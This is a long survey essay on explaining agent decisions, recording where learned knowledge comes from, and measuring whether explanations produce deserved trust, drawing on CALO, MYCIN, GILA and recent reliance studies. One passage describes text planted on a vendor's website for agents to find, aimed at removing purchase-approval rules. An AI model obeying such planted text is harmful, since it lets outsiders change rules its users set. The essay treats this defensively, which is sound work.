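| What ruled out the alternative? | No separate support | Belief |
| Why prefer it to a possible alternative? | Optional part of applicability | Preference |
| Why is it still unfinished? | Termination | Not covered |

Which of these reasons an answer needs depends on how the agent chose. If CALO goes down a fixed list and asks the first vendor with the laptop in stock, "A and B had none in stock" fully explains why it asked C. If it chooses freely among the vendors with stock, the answer must also explain why C was better than the others. A user told only that CALO preferred C may still ask why. Winikoff notes that developers can make the explanation more precise by adding how each option affects what the agent values, such as price.

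Preferences can also change between a decision and the question about it. In *AgentSpeaX*, Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues handle this by taking goals, beliefs and preferences from what the agent executed and attaching a time to each. If CALO preferred the cheapest vendor in April and the fastest one in June, its explanation of the April order should cite price. The method assumes that the agent has explicit plans with conditions. Winikoff and colleagues warn that plans generated by a language model may be harder to trace because they lack a stable structure.

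MYCIN could answer some questions about rejected options. In another example from Scott and colleagues, the doctor asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus. It replies that rule 33 could have identified the organism as streptococcus but failed. If the doctor asks why, it explains that the rule required a round organism and this one was rod-shaped. MYCIN could do this because its record included failed rules and the clause that had stopped each one. Gilbert points out that questions about why something isn't true have an indefinite number of possible answers, most of them irrelevant. MYCIN left the doctor to choose which failed rules to look into, which becomes tedious when there are 20 rather than one.

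A recent system for BDI agents narrows the search by comparing two plans. Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, use the example of a household robot that orders beer online when its owner expected it to fetch one from the fridge. Their method can also be applied to office work. Suppose CALO pays a conference fee by invoice, and the user expected it to pay by credit card:

1. Find the plan that led to the action, which is to pay by invoice.
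2. Find a plan that would have led to the expected action. If there are several, take the one whose conditions are most like those of the real plan.
3. List the conditions that the expected plan has and the real plan lacks. In symbols, Δ = Pre(expected) \ Pre(real), where Pre is a plan's trigger and conditions, and the backslash means "without". Here, Δ contains one condition, that the fee is under $500.
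4. Search backward from the decision for the last event that left this condition unmet. In this case, CALO read a fee of $520 on the conference website.

The answer is short and easy to check: "I paid by invoice because the fee was $520, and I use the card only for fees under $500." In the robot example, the corresponding event was finding no beer in the fridge. The search looks for a condition that failed, so when both plans could have run and the agent ranked one higher, the explanation has to come from the ranking.

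The payment answer also suggests that a lower fee would have changed the decision, but it doesn't prove this, because the card might also have expired. To find out, somebody has to run the decision again with a lower fee.

*Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a module Johnson built before ICEE, and how it explained a simulated fighter pilot's decision to start using weapons. Debrief disconnected the decision process from the simulator and reran it, removing one fact at a time to see whether the pilot would do something else. It needed seven reruns, two to establish that the other aircraft was relevant and five to find out which facts about it were. Debrief also reported that in a slightly different situation the pilot might have flown closer to the other aircraft.

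Removing facts one at a time can miss reasons that were each sufficient alone. Suppose CALO chooses vendor B because B is both the cheapest and the fastest, and either reason would have been enough. Removing only the price or only the delivery time doesn't change the choice, so testing them separately would wrongly suggest that neither mattered. The explainer would have to remove both together to show that they did. Johnson acknowledges that Debrief might also fail to detect when a decision depended on something being absent. An office assistant makes many decisions like that, such as going ahead with an order because nobody has objected.

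None of these methods can explain why a rule exists. ICEE can tell the user that GetQuotes requires three quotes because the requirement is in the task's termination branch, but if the user then asks "Why three?", the tree doesn't contain an answer. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* describes the same limit in MYCIN. The program interpreted WHY as a question about how a piece of information would be useful, and it had no stored justifications for its rules. Hasling and colleagues add that the order of the clauses in a MYCIN rule often reflected a medical strategy that the program couldn't explain, such as confirming that a patient had meningitis before considering whether it was bacterial.

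The purchasing department may want three quotes because of an audit, a legal requirement or a long-standing habit. If nobody recorded the reason with the procedure, the most useful thing an assistant can do is tell the user who wrote the procedure.

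## Tracing learned knowledge back to its sources

If a colleague in purchasing wrote the laptop procedure, an assistant can tell a user who wrote it, but a procedure that CALO learned has no single author. One person gave a demonstration, a learning program generalized from it, and somebody else may have changed the result later by typing an instruction. Any of these steps could have introduced a mistake.

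CALO's users wanted to know where its information came from, and the researchers had been working on this before the interviews. McGuinness and Pinheiro da Silva (2003) wrote that users may need to know which source an answer came from, how recent the source is and how authoritative it is. They added that when a program derives information that no source states, users may also need to see the derivation.

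### What to store

The record depends on what the user is asking about. Here is what an office assistant would need for a fact, a classification and a learned procedure:

| | Fact | Classification | Learned procedure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example | Vendor A charges $1,450 | This email belongs in the Purchases folder | Buying equipment takes two steps |
| Source | Vendor A's product page | Emails that the user filed earlier | A recorded demonstration |
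| Author | Vendor A | The user who filed them | The person who gave the demonstration |
| Time | When the vendor updated the page, and when CALO read it | When the classifier last trained | When the demonstration took place |
| Method | Text extraction | The learning algorithm and its version | The learning algorithm and its version |
| Later changes | A corrected price | Emails that the user moved elsewhere | Instructions that edited the procedure |

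Each fact needs two timestamps, one for when CALO read it and one for when the source last updated it, because CALO could read a page this morning that the vendor last updated a year ago. The record may also need to show where the source got its information. CALO's laptop procedure requires quotes from three different sources, but if three resellers copy their prices from the same outdated list, CALO effectively has one quote. It can detect this only if the record traces the prices past the resellers to that list.

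The assistant should keep the exact words of each instruction that changes a procedure, along with the versions of the procedure before and after the change. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether the user gave a bad instruction or CALO misunderstood a good one.

### Provenance, justification and trust in PML

ICEE kept this information in PML, the format it also used for its justification trees. In *PML 2*, McGuinness and Pinheiro (2007) describe splitting the format into three modules, partly to make it easier to maintain and reuse. According to *Proof Markup Language*, a short overview from the TPTP library of test problems for theorem provers, the provenance module is for recording properties of the entities used, the justification module for encoding the reasons for conclusions, and the trust module for explaining assertions about belief.

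In the laptop order, provenance would record that a price came from vendor A's page on Tuesday. The justification would explain why CALO counted that price as one of its three quotes. The trust module could record that the purchasing department rates vendor A as reliable. If vendor A then ships two wrong laptops, the department can lower its rating without changing the rest of the record. Two departments can also rate the same vendor differently without storing the price twice.

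PML represented deduction, task execution and learning in the same way, as conclusions with steps and premises behind them:

| Type of result | Conclusion | What supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deduction | Vendor C's quote doesn't count | The quoted model has 8 GB of memory and the specification requires 16 GB |
| Task execution | CALO is executing GetQuotes | The task's purpose, its starting conditions and its unmet ending condition |
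| Learning | Buying equipment takes two steps | A demonstration and the algorithm that generalized from it |

A user can therefore trace an order back to the procedure that produced it, and then to the demonstration from which CALO learned that procedure, even though different parts of CALO handled each stage.

The shared format also hides the fact that the learning step, unlike the deduction, can reach a false conclusion from true premises, since one demonstration rarely shows how to handle every future purchase. An explainer should word the two differently, for instance by adding "learned from one example" to the learning step.

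### What ICEE could do with learned procedures

In 2007, ICEE already accepted questions about where a procedure came from. McGuinness and colleagues report initial implementations of all the components they describe, but their list of current work includes explaining procedures that had been extended or updated through instruction or demonstration, as well as further work on provenance.

In the abstract of the symposium version, McGuinness and colleagues describe a framework that combines task explanation with earlier work on deduction. They add learning in the updated version's abstract, but both versions list procedure learning as unfinished work. In the symposium version, they also note that an assistant whose procedures keep changing may have to explain what has changed and why. This is harder than naming a procedure's origin because it requires a history of versions.

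Editing learned procedures was still a problem two years later. In *From Geek to Sleek*, Spaulding, Blythe and colleagues (2009) present a system that learned executable procedures from demonstration and instruction. They found that no existing technique fully supported ordinary users in creating, using and modifying such procedures, and called their own system a first step.

By 2011, Glass could include machine learning in the same framework, and in the thesis explored using explanations to improve the learning. A user who can see why the assistant made a mistake can give the learning program more information than just "wrong".

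The group also applied PML to a system unrelated to office work. *Generalized Integrated Learning Architecture (GILA)*, a project page from the Tetherless World Constellation, McGuinness's research group at Rensselaer, describes a platform that learned from problems a human expert had solved. Its test problem was resolving conflicts between aircraft that needed the same airspace.

Michaelis, Ding and McGuinness (2009), in *Towards the Explanation of Workflows*, designed an explainer for GILA. It works in three steps:

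1. Find the provenance information in GILA's logs and convert it to PML 2.
2. Build a simplified network of the states GILA went through, with the relationships between them and an explanation for each.
3. Draw the network as a graph whose arrows never loop back, so that the user can trace any result to what came before it.

Michaelis and colleagues argue that a well-structured log isn't enough to make a complex system understandable. Their design is evidence that PML could be reused, but it also needed a new kind of network and a new display, whereas the ICEE group had expected that moving to another task system would require only a new wrapper. GILA may not be a fair test of that expectation, because it was a group of cooperating learners rather than a BDI agent.

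### A purchase without approval

Suppose that in March an employee called Dana buys a $90 keyboard while CALO records the steps. The company requires approval only for orders above $500, so Dana gets a quote and places the order. CALO learns a procedure called BuyEquipment from these steps. In May, someone else asks CALO for a $1,450 laptop, and CALO orders it without approval.

The user asks why CALO didn't get approval. ICEE's justification can supply only a correct and rather useless answer, that BuyEquipment has no approval step. The provenance record is more helpful:

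| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Procedure | BuyEquipment, version 1 |
| Learned from | One demonstration |
| Demonstrated by | Dana, March 4 |
| Item | Keyboard, $90 |
| Recorded steps | Get a quote, send the order |
| Changes since then | None |

A user who knows about the $500 limit can now see the likely cause. The demonstration fits the rules "no approval under $500", "no approval for keyboards" and "no approval ever" equally well, and CALO's procedure in effect follows the last one.

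The user could fix the procedure more quickly and precisely by typing "Get approval for orders above $500" than by demonstrating an expensive purchase. A demonstration would leave CALO with one example at $90 and another at $1,450, and the limit could be anywhere in between. CALO should save the corrected procedure as version 2, together with the instruction and its author, and list every order that used version 1. Someone needs to review any of those orders that cost more than $500.

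The record could still be misleading. The keyboard may have needed approval, and Dana may have got it by phone. CALO records only what happens on the computer, so the table would look the same either way. The user should therefore ask Dana before changing the procedure, and can do so because the record includes a name.

In *An Ensemble Architecture for Learning Complex Problem-Solving Techniques from Demonstration*, Zhang, Shrestha and colleagues varied the types of solution that an expert demonstrated to GILA. An expert can resolve an airspace conflict by changing an airspace's altitude, shape or time. The expert changed only altitudes in one version of the test, altitudes and shapes in another, and all three in the last. GILA's several learners studied the same demonstration separately. Two of them, one that learned decision rules and one that stored past cases, never proposed a type of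 change that the expert hadn't shown them.

Unlike the first two learners, a third always considered every possible change internally, so it tried something else when altitude changes failed to resolve a conflict. "Nobody demonstrated that" would be a good explanation for a gap in the first two learners' behavior but a bad one for a gap in the third's, so the record has to include the learning method as well as the demonstration.

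GILA also shows how an assistant can lose track of where its knowledge came from. After learning from the expert, it practiced on a problem for which it had the goal but not the steps, then treated its own solution as another expert demonstration. Practice prevented at least one bad decision, moving an airspace over enemy territory, but the average score over six scenarios hardly changed (0.9156 with practice and 0.9138 without). Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this approach doesn't properly handle contradictions between the two kinds of demonstration. If CALO likewise learned from its own laptop order, two independent examples would appear to support skipping the approval, so the record should mark one of them as CALO's own work.

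GILA was built on the assumption that its experts were never wrong and never disagreed. To drop that assumption, Zhang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to better experts and flagging stored cases that lead to poor solutions. Both ideas require knowing which expert or case a piece of knowledge came from. They also propose telling a learner, which is a program rather than a human user, why the system rejected its solution, so that it can learn from the explanation.

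### Correcting a classifier through its explanation

An email classifier has no steps for the user to edit, so users usually correct it by moving a misfiled email to the right folder. This gives the classifier one more example but doesn't identify what the classifier got wrong.

Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, studied what feedback users could give a learning system. They had people think aloud while advising the system, hoping the advice would improve both the system's accuracy and the users' understanding of it. The participants were willing to give a lot of detailed feedback, and some of it looked suitable for a learning algorithm to use.

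Researchers later built the correction into the explanation itself, an approach known as explanatory debugging. It is easiest to follow with naive Bayes, a common method of sorting text. For two folders, the classifier calculates

odds = (prior odds) × Π (over words w) P(w | Purchases) / P(w | Travel)

The prior odds compare how many emails each folder usually gets. Each fraction compares how often a word appears in the two folders. Odds above 1 favor Purchases.

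Suppose an email has the subject "Invoice: conference registration" and both folders get the same number of emails. "Invoice" is 8 times as common in Purchases, "conference" is 4 times as common in Travel, and "registration" is 1.5 times as common in Travel. The odds in favor of Purchases are 8 × 1/4 × 1/1.5 = 1.33, or a 57% probability, so the email goes to the wrong folder.

The explanation shows the user these three words and their weights. The user decides that "conference" should count for more and raises its weight from 4 to 12. The odds fall to 8 × 1/12 × 1/1.5 = 0.44, a probability of 31%, and the email moves to Travel.

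The change also moves the invoice for a conference phone to the wrong folder. If "phone" is equally common in both folders, the odds for that email were 8 × 1/4 = 2, which put it in the right folder, but they are now 8 × 1/12 = 0.67. The program should therefore show which existing emails a change would move before applying it. Experiments with this type of feedback found the same problem on a larger scale. Letting users adjust keywords improved accuracy, but in the early stages, when the classifier had few examples, its behavior often swung widely.

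The program also needs to record where each correction came from. If the classifier retrains and recalculates all its weights, the user's change to "conference" is lost unless the program has marked it as the user's. People notice such losses because they tend to expect a model to improve whether or not they have given it feedback. Explaining a poor model to people who can't correct it also frustrates them.

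People with no training in computer science could use prototypes of this kind to improve their assistants without needing much time. But a list of words is unusually easy to correct, because the user understands every item on it and the program can apply each change exactly as the user made it.

### From PML to PROV

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains the web's technical standards, published a general standard for provenance called PROV. It describes the world in terms of entities (such as a document or a procedure), activities that use or produce them, and agents responsible for them. An agent can be a person, an organization or a program. In PROV's terms, part of the keyboard case would look like this:

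```
LaptopOrder        wasGeneratedBy    PurchaseRun
PurchaseRun        used              BuyEquipment_v1
BuyEquipment_v1    wasGeneratedBy    LearningRun
LearningRun        used              Demonstration
Demonstration      wasAttributedTo   Dana
BuyEquipment_v2    wasDerivedFrom    BuyEquipment_v1
```

By reading down the first five lines, the user can trace the laptop order back to Dana. Software can also search in the opposite direction, from BuyEquipment_v1 to every order that depended on it. If the links have confidence levels, the software can automatically lower confidence in everything that came from the demonstration when the demonstration is in doubt.

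PROV can record that a purchase used a procedure, but it has no core term for the inference rule that turns premises into a conclusion. In *The Provenance Markup Language (PML 3.0)*, Lebo, McCusker and colleagues extended PROV with what they considered the best parts of PML 2. Their version can represent whether an agent believes, disbelieves or is ignorant of a piece of information, which separates a purchasing department that distrusts a vendor from one that has never heard of it.

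These records are useful again with language-model agents, because the agents can learn from a user without any change to the model. An agent saves a note or a set of instructions as text and loads it in a later session. The saved text is much like a procedure that CALO learned, and the software around the model can record its source.

Suppose an agent's notes include the sentence "Orders from vendor B don't need approval." The agent may have learned this from the purchasing department or copied it from vendor B's website, where somebody put it for agents to find. The note reads the same in the model's context either way, so the surrounding software should attach the source when it saves the note and refuse to let text from a website change the approval rules.

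The agent shouldn't fill in the source field itself, because the entry would then be only the agent's account. For example, "The user prefers vendor B" may be the agent's guess from two orders, so the record should keep those orders along with the guess.

### Behavior with no single source

An agent that reads vendor B's page can at least cite it, but if the agent prefers vendor B because of something the model learned in training, it may have nothing to cite. Training repeatedly adjusts the same parameters in response to an enormous amount of text. Thousands of reviews, advertisements and forum posts may each have contributed slightly to the preference, and the model doesn't store a list of them.

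One can still define what it would mean for a training example z to be a source of an output q. Train the model again without z and measure how much less likely q becomes:

effect(z) = L(q, without z) − L(q, with z)

L is the loss, which is higher when the model assigns the output a lower probability. A positive effect means that z made the output more likely. Measuring this effect for every example is infeasible because each one requires a new training run.

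Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the effect without retraining:

effect(z) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples. The gradients ∇L(q) and ∇L(z) describe how small parameter changes would alter the loss on the output q and the training example z. The Hessian, H, describes how the training loss curves around the final parameters. Roughly, the estimate is large if learning z pushed the parameters in a direction that also made q more likely.

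For a model with a billion parameters, H has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss and that removing z would shift the parameters only slightly. The results are best read as a ranking of documents worth looking at.

Removing sources one at a time can also hide the influence of repeated information. If 200 web pages praise vendor B, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page gets a low score even if together they produced the preference. Johnson's Debrief had the same weakness when it removed one fact at a time from a simulated pilot's decision.

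Anyone with access to the training data can instead search it for passages that match the model's output word for word. This works well for quotations and distinctive phrases, but finds much less when the model has paraphrased. A habit such as skipping approvals has no particular wording to search for. Even when a passage matches, the model might have produced the same words without it.

Tracing a behavior to its training data is most practical for a small, separate stage of training. Suppose a company trains an agent further on 500 of its past orders, and the agent starts to skip approvals. The company suspects 40 orders from the sales department. It can train one copy without those 40 orders and another without 40 orders chosen at random, then test both copies and the original on the same 100 simulated purchases. If the original skips 30 approvals, the copy missing the random orders skips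 29, and the copy missing the sales orders skips 3, the sales orders are very likely the cause. Since training involves chance, the company should repeat the comparison a few times.

Even then, the company can't delete the habit from the agent the way the user in the keyboard case could edit BuyEquipment. It has to retrain the agent or add a rule outside the model. An employee who finds a mistake in that rule can look up who wrote it and change it.

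## Testing whether explanations earn deserved trust

Glass and colleagues judged that explanation could address five of their eight themes and partly address two more. For each theme, the table below lists something an explanation could offer and a result that would show the explanation was working.

| Theme | What an explanation could offer | A result that would show it worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
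| Poor usability | Nothing that prevents slowness or crashes | None, because the software needs repairs |
| Being ignored | How CALO used the request | Users repeat the same request less often |
| Context-sensitive questions | Answers about the current task | Users find the cause of a delay by themselves |
| Amount of feedback | More detail when the user asks for it | Users notice important changes |
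| Transparency | The goal and conditions behind a task | Users correctly predict the next step |
| Provenance | The source of a fact or procedure | Users catch outdated prices |
| Mismatched expectations | What CALO has and hasn't learned | Users delegate only the tasks that CALO can do |
| Autonomy and verification | Past and planned steps | Users stop wrong orders before they go out |

Matching features to complaints is a reasonable way to design software, but it doesn't measure the features' effect. Glass and colleagues planned to compare systems with and without explanation but don't appear to have published any results. The evidence therefore has to come from other systems, most of them quite unlike CALO.

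### Why one measurement isn't enough

Suppose an assistant proposes 100 actions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and a user accepts or rejects each one. Here are some invented results:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right actions accepted | 60 of 80 | 74 of 80 |
| Wrong actions accepted | 5 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| All actions accepted | 65 | 93 |
| Correct decisions | 75 | 75 |

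A correct decision means accepting a right action or rejecting a wrong one. The user makes 60 + 15 = 75 correct decisions without explanations and 74 + 1 = 75 with them. With explanations, the user accepts 28 more actions and would probably report more trust, but makes no more correct decisions and accepts nearly four times as many wrong actions.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call it over-reliance when a user accepts incorrect advice and under-reliance when a user rejects correct advice. One can turn both into rates and add a measure of how well the user tells right actions from wrong ones:

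- over-reliance = wrong actions accepted / all wrong actions
- under-reliance = right actions rejected / all right actions
- discrimination = share of right actions accepted − share of wrong actions accepted

In the example, explanations cut under-reliance from 25% to 7.5% but raise over-reliance from 25% to 95%. Discrimination falls from 50 percentage points to −2.5, so the user can no longer distinguish actions that deserve trust from those that don't.

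Accepting all 100 actions without looking would produce 80 correct decisions, more than with either version, but it isn't necessarily a good policy because some mistakes waste more time than others. Suppose rejecting a right action wastes 20 minutes and accepting a wrong one wastes two hours. The user without explanations loses 20 × 20 + 5 × 120 = 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. The user with explanations loses 6 × 20 + 19 × 120 = 2,400 minutes, or 40 hours, the same as if they had accepted everything.

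Researchers need to measure trust separately from behavior because trust can change first. A simple method is to ask users before each decision, "How likely is it, as a percentage, that this order is right?" Of the orders a user rates at 90%, about nine in ten should turn out to be right. But if 80 of 100 orders are right, a user who answers 80% every time would pass this check without knowing which 20 are wrong. Researchers therefore also have to compare the ratings for right orders with those for wrong ones.

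Questionnaires about trust in general can't show whether that trust is deserved. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and linked explainability, through understanding and trust, to how much people relied on AI. All the answers were self-reported, so they can't establish whether the reliance was appropriate, a limitation stated in the paper.

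### What experiments have found

In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) tested explanations of a system's decisions on more than 200 people. Participants who learned why the system acted as it did understood it better and trusted it more, but higher trust alone doesn't show that they would have rejected a wrong result.

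Bansal and colleagues (2021) looked at this more directly in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Participants and the AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, as in the invented example.

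Meta-analyses, which combine many studies, suggest that both findings are fairly typical. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in explainability are associated with only about 4% of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate, which seems too strong. Sixty of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, so the result is weak evidence of what people did.

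In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) measured whether people made more accurate decisions. The analysis covers 27 articles about classification tasks, in which people choose among fixed options. It expresses each effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means an improvement of 5 points.

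AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 compared with no help, but most of that gain came from the advice. Explanations added 0.09 over advice alone, or less than one percentage point on that scale. This added gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in studies with a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The type of explanation didn't make a significant difference. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change to get another result, had an effect of −0.02.

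An average effect near zero could result from large benefits in some settings and harm in others. Haag's results give only limited support to this, because removing five unusual estimates eliminated most of the between-study variation not explained by chance.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) used a more demanding standard. They analyzed 106 experiments and compared people working with AI to either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. The combinations did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23. Explanations made no significant difference.

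The result did depend on whether people or the AI system were better at the task. In one study Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, an AI system detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. For classifying bird images, the AI system again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to follow the AI.

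If that is right, an office assistant should gain most from explanations about things the user knows better than it does. An employee can easily tell whether a laptop is too heavy to carry to client meetings, and so can correct an explanation that lists weight among the reasons for choosing it. The same employee may be unable to judge whether $1,450 is a fair price, and would mostly have to take it on trust if the explanation said the price was competitive.

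Some experiments do show a clear benefit. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training interpreted radiology reports with the help of AI predictions. Their final decisions were more likely to match the experts' answers when they also saw an explanation. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, describes studies in which heatmaps helped people with complex visual tasks. It also covers studies in which explanations slowed people down or added to their mental load, especially when they got several types at once.

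Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Attempts to improve such reliance had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, who may have lacked the knowledge to use an explanation well.

Most of this research concerns whether to accept an answer, but CALO's users also wanted to know what it was doing and when it would finish. If CALO tells a user that vendor C's quote is missing, the user learns something they could hardly have worked out alone and can phone the vendor. Accuracy in classification tasks doesn't measure that benefit, so the weak average results don't show whether that part of ICEE works. A better test would measure how long users take to discover and fix a delay.

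### Reviewing an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied an agent more like CALO. The agent, which used the language model GPT-3.5, wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday task and then carried it out in a simulation. The 248 participants each worked on six tasks. Depending on their group, they could edit the plan, supervise the individual steps, do both, or neither.

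He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome, and experts rated it from 1 to 5. They scored calibrated trust in the plan as:

CT = I(trust = yes and quality = 5) + I(trust = no and quality < 5)

The indicator I equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so a participant scores 1 by trusting a perfect plan or distrusting an imperfect one. Three of the six plans were imperfect.

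The average score was 0.50, no better than tossing a coin. Since the plans were fixed for participants who couldn't edit them, one can work backward from the scores to the share who trusted each plan. These are the results for the group that could neither edit plans nor supervise steps:

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Agent succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency | Imperfect | 89% | 0% |
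| Pay a credit card bill | Imperfect | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Imperfect | 90% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of these participants trusted an imperfect plan and 87% trusted a correct one, so their discrimination, measured as in the invented example, was about one percentage point.

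In the currency task, for example, the flaw was easy to miss because the plan mentioned everything the user had asked for. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction every time.

A weakness of the formula from He and colleagues is that it counts trust in the credit card plan as miscalibrated, even though the imperfect plan usually worked and people who trusted it were mostly right about the outcome. The Japan plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't meet the user's requirements, which no one could have foreseen by reading the plan. A test should therefore score trust in a plan and trust in its outcome against different standards.

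Letting people intervene didn't improve calibrated trust, and its effect on performance was mixed. Editing the plan raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to about 10%. On the alarm task, it lowered the rate from 95% to 75% among people who didn't supervise the steps, because some of them edited a correct plan and made it wrong. Supervising the steps raised the success rate on the Japan trip task from 6% to 23%. Involvement also increased participants' mental load.

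GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current agents would fail far less often on tasks like these, but they may not be easier to supervise. If an agent makes one mistake in 200 actions, people get little practice at finding mistakes and have good reason to expect the next action to be fine.

The experiment also can't show whether people are more careful when money is at stake. All three tasks that people considered risky had imperfect plans, and all three low-risk tasks had correct ones, so the effects of risk and plan quality can't be separated.

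### How supervision changes with experience

Usage data can cover far more people than an experiment and follow them for longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, the agent asked for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this share had passed 40% by 750 sessions.

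But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift, as users gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Users have more occasions to interrupt an agent that works without asking. People who had bad experiences may also have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions, leaving a more satisfied group. Only some interruptions concern mistakes. In 32% of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, people supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

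The data's main limitation is that it measures how much users rely on the agent, not whether they should. A user who automatically approves every action may have learned that the agent is dependable for a certain kind of work, or may just be tired of clicking. Anthropic can't tell these apart without knowing which actions were wrong.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) comes closer. Users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests, which could be sensible if nearly all the requests were harmless. To find out, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, which replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

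They rejected the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and may have assumed that nothing they approved could do much damage. That could partly explain the low catch rate, but it doesn't readily explain why the rate fell as requests accumulated.

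Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presented for approval. This seems to conflict with He and colleagues' results, but Claude Code's users were usually reviewing plans for their own projects and knew what they wanted, while He and colleagues gave people tasks that weren't their own. People can also reject a plan because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach. The rejection rate therefore suggests that people read plans, but doesn't show how many flawed ones they caught.

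For an assistant like CALO, this favors one request to approve the laptop purchase over ten requests to open vendors' pages. The single request should come before payment and show the model, price and vendor. It still needs testing, because even a careful user can miss an error that the summary leaves out.

CALO's users were reluctant to let it buy anything, even though its purchases were simulated. Agents can now spend real money. According to Fortune, OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that can shop through the accounts a user connects, became available in December 2026 to people paying $20 a month.

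This doesn't necessarily mean that people have become more trusting. CALO's users were SRI employees taking part in a test, while people who connect an account to a shopping agent have chosen a product for what it does. They also choose once and may then let many purchases through without deciding on each one. The number of people who connect their accounts would indicate reliance, but judging whether their trust is deserved would also require knowing how many purchases were wrong and how many of those the users stopped.

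Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the tool calls made through its public API as irreversible, although its own model did the classifying. If that share is typical, an assistant could ask for approval of every irreversible action without interrupting very often. These requests would do less to protect a user who had got used to approving everything.

### Do explanations persuade or inform?

Critics argue that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence instead of evaluating what it says. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes this objection and cites a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong. If so, an explanation could increase trust while conveying nothing, and improving the writing would only make it more persuasive.

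The usual reply is that explanations help when they make an answer cheaper to check. A simple rule shows how both effects can occur. A user who wants to save time should check a result if

C < q × L

C is the time needed to check, q is the user's estimate of the chance that the result is wrong, and L is the time lost if an error goes uncaught. For simplicity, we assume a check always finds the error.

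Suppose the wrong laptop would waste two hours of the user's time, and the user thinks there is a 20% chance that CALO has chosen the wrong one. The expected loss is 0.2 × 120 = 24 minutes. If checking takes 30 minutes, the user won't check. An explanation that puts the vendor's specification next to the user's requirements might cut the time to 5 minutes, which would make checking worthwhile.

But if the explanation is so convincing that the user's estimate of the chance that CALO is wrong drops to 3%, the expected loss becomes 3.6 minutes, and the user skips even the five-minute check. This is fine if CALO is wrong only 3% of the time. If it is still wrong 20% of the time, the explanation has led the user to skip a worthwhile check, even though it also made checking six times faster.

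The same explanation can therefore both persuade and inform, and how much it does of each may depend on how much the user already trusts the assistant. *Show me the evidence* (2026) studied this in fact-checking, where people saw an AI system's verdict and could consult its explanation and the underlying evidence. People who trusted the system less tended to use the evidence, while those who trusted it more tended to use the explanation. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlation between trust and use of explanations was small (0.26) and doesn't show whether either caused the other.

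This is a problem for a builder who relies on sources to keep users careful, because the people most likely to open the sources are already careful. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, hypothesizing that this reduces under-reliance without an equal increase in over-reliance. In an office assistant, this would mean withholding reasons from users who already trust it, and they might reasonably object. It would be better to give everyone reasons on request and to show trusting users something that might reveal an error.

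*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* suggests requiring users to actively verify a result, for example by asking them why it might be wrong. CALO could ask the user to select the laptop's memory size from the vendor's page before approving the order. This check would be tedious for a $20 cable, so the builder should reserve it for expensive or irreversible actions. Users could also start doing it out of habit, without thinking, just as they might click "approve".

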